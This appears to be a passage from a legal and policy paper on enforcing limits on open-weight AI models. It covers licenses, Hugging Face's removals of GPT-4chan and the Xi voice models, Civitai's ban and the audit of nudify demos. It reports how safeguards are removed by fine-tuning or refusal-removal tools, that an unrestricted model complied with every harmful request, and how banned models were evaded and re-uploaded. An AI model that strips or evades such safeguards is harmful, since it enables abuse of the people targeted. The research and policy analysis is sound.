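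A ban on disparaging people is easier to defend than the terms in these cases because it restricts what someone uses a model for. Much would depend on how the developer framed its complaint. An objection that the community's app insulted people would concern conduct that copyright law does not cover. An objection that the programmer had fine-tuned the model on the doctrine would look much more like a copyright claim, because the developer would be trying to control the making of a modified version. A license that counts fine-tuning as a forbidden use covers the community's activity at the earliest stage, but the fine-tuning claim may also be the most vulnerable to preemption.

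### Other statutes and the problem of damages

The developer might also invoke the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, and argue that its safety training was a lock that the programmer broke. But weights that anyone may download have no lock on them, and the Copyright Office takes the view that fine-tuning a model to avoid its safeguards is not circumvention.

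The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, offers developers little more help. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer do not break this law merely by using it for a purpose its owner forbids. Some scholars argue that removing a model's safeguards could still give a user unauthorized access to abilities the developer had blocked. Henderson and Lemley find this argument unconvincing because the developer has already handed over the whole model.

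A developer who won a contract claim would still have to prove a loss. It gave the model away, so it is owed no fees, and it lost no sales when a few hundred people used the model to read sermons on their laptops. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing the organizers of a disinformation campaign after news reports blamed the company for its role. The community's public app could damage a developer's reputation in the same way, although the harm would be hard to quantify. Private use could do so only if someone discovered it.

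A court order might be more useful to the developer than money. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* explains that Meta can end the Llama 3 license after any breach and require the user to delete the model. A court could order the programmer to delete his copies, but other members would keep theirs unless the order also covered them, for example because they were knowingly helping him defy it.

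### How a developer could win

The best precedent for developers is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), which gives open-source licenses much of their force. Robert Jacobsen released free model-train control software under an open-source license, and a competitor used parts of it without following the terms. The Federal Circuit held that those terms were conditions of the copyright license, so a person who broke them could be liable for infringement even though the software was free.

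To rely on *Jacobsen*, a developer would have to persuade the court that weights can be copyrighted and that the ban was a condition of the license, not just a promise. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit required such a condition to be connected to a copyright owner's rights. A developer could argue that the ban meets this test because fine-tuning and sharing a model both involve copying or adapting it. But that argument would weaken its contract claim, which is more likely to survive preemption if the ban has little to do with copying.

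The contract claim is probably the better one. A programmer who clicked to accept a specific ban could well lose in a court that follows *ProCD*. Henderson and Lemley expect responsible-use terms to do better than terms that stop people from building competing models. The latter resemble copyright more closely and conflict with competition policy. A judge could see a ban on impersonating people, by contrast, as protecting their privacy. Precise wording would also help, since a ban on using the model to reject job applicants because of their race leaves less room for argument than a ban on disparagement.

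The First Amendment prevents American governments from banning most hateful speech, but it generally does not stop private parties from agreeing to limit their own speech. Henderson and Lemley accept that enforceable terms could let developers restrict some harmful uses that lawmakers cannot. If the community lives in the United States and its doctrine is lawful, a license may therefore be the only legal basis for objecting to the doctrine itself.

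They nevertheless think that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to prohibit. Companies write their terms without public oversight and are more likely to enforce the ones that protect their business. Broad terms can also discourage useful research. Llama 3.2's policy, for instance, prohibited bypassing safety measures and made no exception for researchers acting in good faith. These are good reasons to prefer legislation for serious harms such as sexual images made without consent. They apply less well to hateful but constitutionally protected speech, because American legislators cannot simply replace the license terms with a ban.

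### Courts outside the United States

A suit outside the United States might turn out differently. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars of Canadian and European Union law who also doubt that copyright protects weights. But Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act of 1988 provided for copyright in some computer-generated works with no human author, which would give a developer there an argument that American law lacks. The European Union has a separate right that protects investment in databases, but it is a poor fit for weights because a user cannot look up individual items of data in them.

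Preemption in its American form comes from the division between federal copyright law and state contract law. A French or German court would not apply it, so a developer with a valid contract might find it easier to enforce there. The developer would still face other limits, including European rules against unfair terms in consumer contracts.

The legal force of the Llama 4 clause withholding the license from Europeans depends heavily on whether Meta owns copyright in the weights. If European law gives Meta no such copyright, a person in Paris who gets the weights from a mirror without accepting any terms may not need Meta's permission. Withholding the license would then have little legal effect on that person, though it could still deter a cautious European company.

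### Finding someone to sue

All of this assumes that the developer knows about the community. An open-weight developer lacks the usage logs that a closed model's developer has, so it may know only who accepted the terms on its official download page. That list does not show who later fine-tuned the model or what they trained it to do, and it leaves out everyone who downloaded the model from a mirror.

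The developer would therefore probably not notice private use on members' own computers. It would have a better chance of identifying who rents a server for the group, because American courts can order a hosting company to name a customer. But it would first need a reason to suspect that server, and the administrator could keep outsiders off it.

If someone complained to the developer about the public app, the developer could sue the person behind the store account, provided that person lived somewhere its lawyers could pursue a case. It could also report the app for breaking the store's or hosting company's rules, which would cost far less and would not require it to prove that it owned the weights.

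## GPT-4chan and the Xi Jinping voice models

A model hub can remove a model without suing anyone or proving that someone owns the weights. Hugging Face, the largest general-purpose hub, has done so on political grounds several times. In June 2022 it blocked GPT-4chan, a language model that imitated a racist forum, but copies remained available on other websites. In 2022 and 2023 it removed models that imitated the voice of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, which shows that a hub can also use this power against political satire.

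### How Hugging Face came to block GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a large YouTube audience, made GPT-4chan from GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. He fine-tuned it on a published dataset of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. According to Gorwa and Veale, he then connected the model to a chatbot that posted anonymously on the same board more than 30,000 times. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reports that many users were confused at first but soon concluded from the volume of posts that a bot was writing them.

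On June 3, 2022, Kilcher released a video about the experiment. He also put the model on Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in a demo. The model's page warned that it would probably produce racist, sexist and antisemitic text, and advised against deploying it without strict limits.

Critics soon began posting on the model's discussion page. In the first thread, *Decision to Post*, a user named KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the bot post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, proposed a registration system like those for sensitive medical data, in which applicants describe their research and sign an agreement. Kilcher replied by asking for an example of a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and other free models did not.

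Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the thread three days after the upload. He called the 4chan experiment inappropriate, but said the company had decided after much internal debate to keep the model, provided that the page and the video warned clearly about the model's problems and the demo was off. Delangue thought the model could help researchers study the effects of such training data. He also noted that it had outperformed GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient rejected the TruthfulQA argument because all the models in the comparison had scored below random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so a small lead might only mean that fine-tuning had made the answers more random.

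Other users pointed out that turning off the demo did not address the main danger, which was that someone would download the model and automate its posts, as Kilcher had. Hugging Face had been working on a gating feature, which makes people meet a condition before downloading a model. It rushed the feature out and applied it to GPT-4chan, then soon disabled access altogether. Hugging Face wrote in a notice on the page that using the model for hate speech, spam or harassment on websites that ban bots counted as misuse. It cited no rule that Kilcher had broken, and it did not yet have a content policy that covered the case.

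### The copies that remained

People had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times before the block. One of them uploaded the weights to the Internet Archive and the smaller accompanying files to GitHub. The archive's record, titled *GPT-4chan Model*, lists Kilcher (2022) as creator and dates the upload to June 7, four days after the video. When a researcher in KCramer's thread on Hugging Face complained that the new gate did not work, the uploader posted links to both copies in the thread.

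Text-generation-webui, a popular program for running language models at home, later had a guide to using the model, titled *GPT-4chan*. The guide directed readers to download the model elsewhere because it was no longer on Hugging Face. They also needed some files from GPT-J, the base model, which Hugging Face still hosted. So the block stopped people who would only have clicked a button on Kilcher's page, but anyone willing to follow a short guide could still run the model.

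Other developers have repeated Kilcher's idea with newer base models. Featherless' *GPT4chan-24B* (2025) describes a 24-billion-parameter version that Featherless built on a model from the French company Mistral and runs for its customers. In August 2026, Hugging Face itself hosted frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a reimplementation of GPT-4chan built on a Qwen model. Its developers say they grant access case by case, and only to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose legitimacy they can verify. This is close to what Oakden-Rayner asked for in 2022.

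### The rules Hugging Face wrote

Hugging Face launched its model-sharing service without public terms. Its first terms of service, dated May 2021, required content to be lawful and not misleading, and allowed the company to remove anything it had "a concern" about. A content policy followed in August 2022, two months after the GPT-4chan controversy. It set guidelines for "human" content such as comments, but for "technical" content such as models it only invited public discussion.

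The company dropped that distinction in June 2023. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presented consent as a core value, covering what users see and how the platform represents people's identities. The policy restricted content that promoted discrimination or hate speech, and content that violated an applicable license. Under the policy, staff would also consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Gorwa and Veale observed that some of the bans depended on what a model was designed for and others on the harm it did. Many applied to whatever a model "promotes", which could mean either.

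The current version of Hugging Face's content policy is dated April 10, 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no changes to it by October 2026 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*). The policy still restricts "Content promoting discrimination or hate speech", according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, even when that content is legal. It also requires users to reduce the risk that their uploads could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, a duty that ConductAtlas associates with Australian users. Hugging Face reserves the right to act against content outside its listed categories as the technology changes.

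Enforcement depends heavily on people noticing a model and reporting it. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user can report a repository by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writing a description. The report opens a public discussion on the model's page, where the uploader can respond and outsiders can follow the argument. But anyone who wants the model can also see the report and save a copy before staff decide.

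### From warnings to account closure

Hugging Face can now respond to a problem model with measures of increasing severity:

- **Warnings.** Staff can ask the uploader to change the page or the model. They can also add a "Not for All Audiences" tag or lower the model's ranking.
- **Gating.** The page withholds the files until a visitor logs in and accepts conditions or gets approval.
- **Disabling the demo.** People can no longer try the model on the website, though they can still download it.
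- **Removal.** The hub deletes the files or blocks access to them for everyone.
- **Account closure.** The uploader loses every repository in the account, including those that nobody complained about.

ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes most of these measures from the current policy. In the GPT-4chan case, Hugging Face gated the model and disabled its demo.

Access gates vary widely in how many people they exclude. StarCoder, a code-writing model from the BigCode project, asked users to accept its license and share their contact details. That creates a record of agreement, which could help in a contract dispute, but it turns away almost nobody. Yotsuba's case-by-case approval excludes far more people than removing a demo would. GitHub tried a weaker gate in 2018, when it apparently limited a face-swapping program to logged-in users, and it seems to have dropped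 the restriction the next year.

Even strict access controls depend on the honesty of the people given access, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA models showed. Account closure has a similar limit. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company to close an account with or without cause or notice and commit it to reasonable efforts to delete the account's repositories within 90 days, but state that it will not delete copies made by other users.

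### The singing Xi Jinping

In August 2023 Hugging Face disabled XiJinPing_Singing, a model that apparently let users make recordings of Xi singing whatever they chose. That October, in response to a notice, it removed a similar model named after Winnie the Pooh, a nickname Xi's critics use for him. The uploader of both models had used so-vits-svc, free software that converts one singing voice into another.

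Hugging Face staff explained the first removal in *Ethical issue(s)*, a public discussion on the model's page. They quoted the so-vits-svc license, which forbade using the project for illegal, religious or political activities, and concluded that this use was political. They also said that impersonating someone without consent broke the hub's own rules. They disabled the model "until further review" and invited objections. One user asked why a model of Joe Biden was acceptable and one of Xi was not, and accused the company of spreading Chinese propaganda. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported the discrepancy a few weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China was blocking its website.

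Hugging Face had redacted part of the August request, and Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether it came from the software's developer, a government or someone else. Hugging Face's public index of complaints, *Takedown notices*, has since listed so-vits-svc for both 2023 cases in the place where other entries name the complainant. The 2022 folder of Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* also attributes an earlier notice about a Xi voice model to the developer of so-vits-svc. The developer was therefore the likely source of all three requests. That makes a direct order from the Chinese government less likely, but the developer's reasons remain unknown.

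The ban on impersonation was the better justification because it protects everyone from having their voice copied, whatever their politics. But Hugging Face didn't apply it evenly. Another Xi voice model, made with different software, RVC, was still on the hub in December 2024, although erniu09 had reported it in *Ethical issue(s)* that September for "malicious slander". A second user, frankerpy, complained in *Legal issue(s)* that the account had violated Xi's privacy and warned of legal action. The RVC model may have survived because only ordinary users objected to it, while the developer of so-vits-svc could point to a license.

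GitHub had handled a similar complaint differently. In January 2021, the Beijing Network Industry Association asked it to remove several Xi speech synthesizers, arguing that they harmed China's national honor and interests and broke Chinese law. Gorwa and Veale later found that many were still accessible from European internet addresses, which suggests that GitHub refused to remove them worldwide. GitHub's policy on government requests requires an official agency to identify the illegal content and the law it breaks. GitHub then notifies the affected users, lets them appeal, publishes the request and limits the removal to the relevant territory when it can.

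### One power, two kinds of target

Under GitHub's approach, a Chinese restriction on speech affects users in China at most. Hugging Face, however, enforced a private developer's ban on political activity by removing a satirical model for everyone, including people in countries that protect the right to mock a head of state. Gorwa and Veale note that Hugging Face has no fixed list of licenses it will enforce. Anyone who writes widely used software could therefore put a political restriction in its license and ask Hugging Face to apply it to other people's models.

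Suppose the example community published its model under a license that forbade using it to criticize the group's doctrine. If a former member fine-tuned a copy to parody the group's sermons, the group could report the parody for breaking the license. Hugging Face would probably side with the former member, but it would have to disregard a license term because it disapproved of the term's purpose.

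GitHub's procedure for government requests protects satire better because each request must cite a specific law and be put on public record. But the procedure would not have led to GPT-4chan's removal unless an agency had identified the model as illegal. A hub that wants to exclude hateful but legal models must judge for itself what a model promotes, and different owners or staff could use that discretion to remove satire. Publishing the reasons for each removal and allowing appeals would make mistakes easier to correct, but would not settle which political models deserve removal.

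### Models that no longer refuse

Hugging Face has been more tolerant of models altered so they no longer refuse requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the hub hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" in July 2026, and that many remained in November.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model that refuses nothing can help with all of these even if nobody designed it to. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. In November, the same uploader still offered other unrestricted models, including a gated version of GLM-5.3, and other accounts continued to advertise models for offensive hacking. Hugging Face did not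 answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one. If it removed that model because of its advertised purpose, an uploader could stay within the rules by giving the same weights a blander name.

In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the refusal-removal tool Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but saw distributing the modified models on a mass scale as different.

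GitHub has faced the same problem with ordinary software. In 2021 it removed code demonstrating an attack that hackers were already using against Microsoft's email servers. Security researchers objected that they needed such code for defense. After consulting users, GitHub adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware during an attack. That rule would be hard to apply to a language model, since people usually download the model and run it elsewhere.

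Sexual imagery raises the same doubts about enforcement. Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, described an investigation of these models on Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had moved models there after a rival hub banned them.

Nvidia may soon be responsible for these decisions. Its chief executive, Huang (2026), announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* on September 3 that the chipmaker had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Hugging Face then had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models. Huang promised that it would remain an open platform and support open-weight models "from every model builder". Nvidia could keep that promise and still change the rules on hateful or satirical models, or how strictly staff apply them.

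### Before and after the download

Hugging Face has some influence over what the example community can get before it has a base model. But the programmer wants a general-purpose model that thousands of businesses and researchers also use, and his download looks the same as theirs. If the model has a simple gate, he can accept the terms and give his email address. A gate like Yotsuba's, which requires users to prove that they are legitimate researchers, might stop him, but applying one to every capable model would shut out most of the hub's users. He could also start with one of the models that no longer refuse requests, which would more readily write contempt for other people.

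Once he has the weights, removing the base model or closing his account would not affect his copy. He could fine-tune it and give the result to other members on a memory stick or through the group server.

Hugging Face would regain some influence if the group published its finished model on the hub. A model trained to teach that some people are inferior falls under the ban on promoting discrimination more clearly than GPT-4chan did. Kilcher presented his model as a prank and a research object, while the group sincerely wants to persuade people. Hugging Face could remove the model even though the doctrine is lawful, but someone would have to notice it first. Kilcher announced his model to a large audience, whereas the group's few hundred members could upload theirs under a neutral name and share the link privately.

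If staff did find and remove the model, the group would lose free storage and a respectable-looking page where strangers might discover the model. Members who had already downloaded it could keep using it and upload it elsewhere. Closing the group's account would disrupt the group more if it also ran its public app on Hugging Face's paid hosting service, because the app would stop working until the group found another host.

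## Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai, a model hub for image and video generators, removed every model of a real person because it was losing its ability to take card payments. Journalists had reported since 2023 that people used these models to make sexual images of others without their consent, but Civitai had responded with only smaller changes. Users uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. The ban probably made such models harder for casual users to find, but nobody appears to have measured whether fewer people made the images.

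### How payment companies forced the change

Most of the models were LoRA add-ons that let a general image model draw a particular person, style or act. Civitai accepted models of film stars, minor internet celebrities and private individuals. It also accepted models of specific sexual acts, though it banned users from making nonconsensual pornography. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how people got around that ban. They downloaded a model of a person and a model of a sexual act, combined them on their own computers or rented machines, and posted the results on other sites. Civitai could police its own image generator, but most of this took place elsewhere.

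An earlier 404 Media investigation led Civitai to start blocking prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms in its own generator. People could still download the models and run them without the block.

Payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites, got much more from Civitai. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that, in a first round of changes, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped creators from earning money on depictions of real people, and made those depictions harder to find. The processor was not satisfied and dropped the site. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that from May 23 users could no longer buy Buzz, the currency they spend on generating images, or start new memberships.

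Civitai announced the full ban on May 22. *Policy Update* (2025) describes it as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", which Civitai had to meet within the week. So the company removed the models just to keep negotiating with possible replacement payment processors. The ban covered private people as well as celebrities, and innocent pictures as well as sexual ones. It also covered fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford.

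Civitai also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, an American law against nonconsensual sexual images that President Trump had signed that week. The law may have made payment companies more cautious, but it doesn't explain a ban on harmless pictures of actors. The payment companies' condition explains the ban better. Critics had to persuade Civitai that its models caused harm on other people's computers, and Civitai could reply that its rules already forbade that harm. A payment processor could stop handling the payments that funded the site without winning that argument or proving that anyone had broken a law.

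Other hubs faced the same pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025.

### Where the deleted models went

Civitai users had started an archive on the chat service Discord when the company first mentioned pressure from its payment processor. Maiberg reports that Civitai seemed to have withdrawn many models sooner than the archivists expected, and that one archivist said "many thousands" could not be backed up. A prolific maker of nonconsensual images complained on Telegram that the removals had affected them.

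Many of the saved models reappeared on Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name did not find them. 404 Media located more than 5,000 with the help of Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich who had collected data from Civitai. They supplied a spreadsheet of deleted models with each one's name, old address and SHA-256 hash. The hash is a string of characters calculated from a file's contents, so it stays the same when the file is renamed.

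The archivists had built a separate website where a visitor could enter any of those three details and get a description of the model, sample images and links to copies on Hugging Face. 404 Media's reporter entered the researchers' data there and followed the links. Hugging Face could have used the same list to look for copies itself. Matching hashes would miss a file with even a slight change, but archivists have good reason to keep exact copies.

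Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the copies that 404 Media found were at most about a tenth of them. The reporter may have missed other copies on Hugging Face or elsewhere.

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media. More than a week later the models were still up, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in Transformer, a publication about AI. Transformer also found dozens of models whose names made clear they were for pornography. One, which depicted an actress as a teenager, had been available for almost five months. Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models, and the company removed some but left others and did not ban the main uploaders. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report what they found.

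Transformer checked again in June 2026 and reported in *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* that the model of the teenage-looking actress was gone. Most of the uploaders still had accounts, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files. Another user was offering more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including members of Congress and a senior judge. Hugging Face could have removed all of these tools under its existing ban on sexual content made without consent, but to enforce the ban it needed to look for the files or act against the accounts that kept supplying them.

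### The audit of Hugging Face's demos

Hugging Face hosts browser demos called Spaces. It stores their code and provides the machines that run the models, so it can inspect a demo, require a filter or shut it down for everyone at once. It can't do any of this to a downloaded copy.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, report an audit of Spaces by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. It had three parts:

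- **Safeguards.** On June 25, 2026, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each. They had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the code of those that produced images or video and look for any moderation of prompts, uploaded pictures or results.
- **Capability.** They identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single six-word prompt asking for the same picture, but topless. They did not try to disguise the request.
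- **Demand.** They put up image-editing Spaces of their own and logged what visitors asked for over a week. Visitors always got an error message, never an image.

The percentages have different denominators. Bouchaud and Semenzin give most of these denominators, and the approximate number of Spaces in the code review comes from a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

| Result | Out of |
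|---|---|
| 3% had code to moderate their output, and none moderated prompts or uploaded pictures | nearly 500 Spaces |
| 7 returned an undressed image | 9 leading image-editing models |
| 73% were sexual | 1,081 distinct requests |
| 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture | about 790 sexual requests |
| 6.7% targeted a minor | the same 790 or so |

The test covered only nine models, but its results are hard to dispute because the researchers looked at the images the models generated. The 3% figure is less certain because it depends on a language model's analysis of code, and it covers only safeguards that a Space's creator wrote into that code.

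The 73% figure needs the most care because it covers only requests to the researchers' own demos, not all use of Hugging Face, and it counts requests instead of people. To protect visitors' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they could not tell whether a few visitors had sent many of the requests. Someone who got an error might well have reworded the request and tried again, and removing duplicates would not catch that. The researchers regard 73% as a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. But sexual requests may also collect on Hugging Face because people can remove the background from a photo almost anywhere, while Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse sexual requests, as Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

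### Can the hub check its own demos?

France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, the French police's reporting portal Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. On July 30 Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue at Hugging Face. She asked how the company reviewed Spaces before the public could use them, how many it had found that could produce such images, and how many it had removed. She set a deadline of August 20, but no reply seems to be public.

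According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged to the press a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. The company also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible, and Hassan asked whether it had tried.

AI Forensics responded in August with a prototype program that sends test requests to a Space and examines the results, described in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026). The program uses freely available face-recognition software to check whether the face in the output matches the face in the input, then checks whether the output is sexual. Both checks matter because a nude picture of an invented person violates nobody's consent. Bouchaud and Faddoul report that 83% of the 55 most "trending"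 image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a framework that usually lets other programs send requests automatically. This is their reply to some people's argument that a hub cannot moderate Spaces because each one runs whatever code its creator wrote. Their program found multiple Spaces that could undress people.

The prototype requires someone to decide how similar two faces must be to count as a match. It can miss sexualized pictures of people who are still clothed, and it cannot catch a demo that produces a celebrity's face without an uploaded photo. Bouchaud and Faddoul give no error rates. They show that a hub could routinely test its popular demos and require filters on those that fail, but not that Hugging Face could scan every prompt and output, which the company had called impossible. Routine testing and required filters would be enough to deal with many of the Spaces in the audit, and a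 three-person company could probably afford them.

### Whether removal reduces use

On one view, removals only move models to other sites. The re-uploads to Hugging Face and the survival of commercial "nudifier" websites, which undress people in photos for a fee, support this. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that these sites reached millions of people after the bans of 2025. Five of the leading nudifiers in its sample used services from the internet company Cloudflare, and six out of ten let visitors log in with a Google account.

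Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards are pointless once one unsafe model is available. They cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%. Determined people could still find pirated copies, but others did not bother. Kamachee and colleagues expect the same of sexual deepfakes, particularly because many of the people who make them are teenagers. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while a person who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute and may search for longer.

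They also argue that there are only a few places to apply pressure. They counted search results for each of ten popular families of open-weight video models on Reddit, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 94% of the sexual videos they counted on Civitai, but it also accounted for 91% of the other videos, so most of that concentration reflects Wan's general popularity. Wan's share differed more among the models on Civitai and the archive, where it accounted for 62% of the sexual results and 41% of the rest.

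Their best evidence that inconvenience matters comes from Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the first version on data that included a lot of pornography, then filtered adult content out of the data for version 2. Civitai later listed 37,075 sexual models built on version 1 and only 186 built on version 2. Version 2 was unpopular for other purposes too, but it still had proportionally fewer sexual models, with 0.20 for every nonsexual one compared with 0.49 for version 1. People could have trained version 2 to make pornography, but few did. Many had the easier option of using version 1, which was still available. The comparison therefore shows that people avoid extra work, but not that they made fewer sexual images overall.

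The two views are compatible. After Civitai's ban, a newcomer could no longer type a celebrity's name into a popular website and download a model. They had to know about the archive, look up the old model there and follow a link to a file called "Test model". That probably put off many casual users, but the few hundred people on the archivists' Discord channel had little trouble.

Newer tools have made the ban less important. In 2025 someone typically had to train and share a separate model for each victim. An image-editing model works on anybody and needs only one photo. Recognizable people appeared in just 3.6% of the requests to AI Forensics' demos. Removing celebrity models doesn't protect the other victims, but filters on public demos could protect some of them.

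### Why political models are less exposed

Civitai was vulnerable because it charged users by card for generating images, which takes expensive computing power. A language model that teaches a political doctrine can cost very little to fine-tune, and other people can run it on computers they already own without paying anyone. GPT-4chan and the copies that survived its removal were free.

A payment processor could still threaten the hub that stores a political model, but Hugging Face would be harder to pressure than Civitai. More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, according to Huang, and in June 2026 Delangue said it had passed $100 million in annualized revenue. Under Nvidia, it would also have an owner that could support it through a dispute over card payments. Its business customers might have more influence than a processor, since some of them would not want their models to appear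 beside openly racist ones.

The payment companies that pressed Civitai did not want to be associated with nonconsensual pornography, and they may have no similar policy on lawful political text. But a broad rule can remove political models as a side effect. Two of the models that users moved from Civitai to Hugging Face imitated Vladimir Putin, and people might have wanted them for satire.

Pressure from payment processors would hardly affect the example community. Its members pay nothing to use the model at home, and a few hundred people can easily share the rent of a server. If the group sold subscriptions to its public app by card, a processor could drop it without showing that the doctrine was unlawful. But the group wants converts more than income, so it could make the app free.

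## Australia's rules for platforms that distribute models

Hugging Face and Civitai removed models under their own rules or to satisfy payment companies. Since December 2024, Australian law has also required hubs to act when they learn that someone has used one of their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face changed its terms in 2025 after the regulator raised concerns, but no hub appears to have faced a fine or a court case. The legal duties do not cover lawful doctrines, and the regulator cannot use them to recall a model that someone has downloaded.

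### A legal category for hubs

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes of conduct, which become binding once the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), registers them. If a draft offers too little protection, eSafety can write a standard instead. In May 2023 it rejected the industry's draft for "designated internet services", a broad category that includes most websites and apps other than social media and messaging services. A year later it issued the *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024). A standard is easier to enforce than a code. According to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), eSafety may first direct a company that breaches a code to comply, but it can go straight to court over a breach of a standard.

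Under the standard, a service is a "model distribution platform" if one of its purposes is to make machine learning models available and it allows users to upload models. eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) adds that the category includes websites that mainly share code, if models can also be made available there. Hugging Face and Civitai clearly fit the definition, but a developer's own download page does not, because nobody else can upload to it.

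The standard covers material that Australia's classification system would refuse to classify, which nobody may legally sell or import. Class 1A consists of child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material, and extreme crime and violence. Class 1B consists of less extreme crime and violence, and drug-related material. Most of a hub's duties apply only to child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material.

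### What a hub must do

Under section 13 of the standard, the hub's contract with its users must require uploaders to have taken "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people will use their models to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If someone does use a model in this way, the contract must let the hub remove the model, restrict access to it, suspend users or end the agreement.

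Once the hub becomes aware that an uploader has not taken those steps, it must enforce its terms "in an appropriate way". If eSafety sues, the hub must produce evidence of what it did and why that was enough. The explanatory statement justifies placing this burden on the hub because only the hub knows an account's history and the context of a breach. Hugging Face never explained why it removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left similar ones online. If eSafety sued it in a case about terrorism or child exploitation, it would have to justify such a decision with evidence.

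Under the standard, whether an action is appropriate depends on factors such as the nature of the material, how much the action would reduce the risk, and the scale and reach of the service. A large hub therefore has to do more than a hobbyist's website. The standard doesn't set a deadline. It also doesn't require deletion, so a large hub can still argue that gating a model was enough.

If a hub becomes aware that someone has used one of its models to make prohibited material, section 15(4) requires it to take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model, even if the uploader has broken no rule. The explanatory statement says this includes models that people used after downloading them. So if the police found abuse images on a private laptop and told Hugging Face which model had made them, the company would have to take appropriate action on its hosted copy.

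Hubs must also work to deter and disrupt misuse. They must give users a way to report material, and they must investigate those reports and tell the complainant the outcome. Once every 12 months, eSafety can demand a compliance report that states how many models broke the relevant terms, how the hub found them and what it did in response.

Hubs have lighter duties than websites that generate material for their users. A website whose image generator can make prohibited material must prevent such outputs and regularly test its models. A hub does not take on these duties just because visitors can run a hosted model on its website. This exception is questionable for Hugging Face's Spaces, because the company could test them.

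### Hugging Face and the nudify company

The maximum penalty for each breach is 30,000 penalty units for an individual and five times as much for a corporation. At A$330 a unit, the maximum for a corporation is A$49.5 million.

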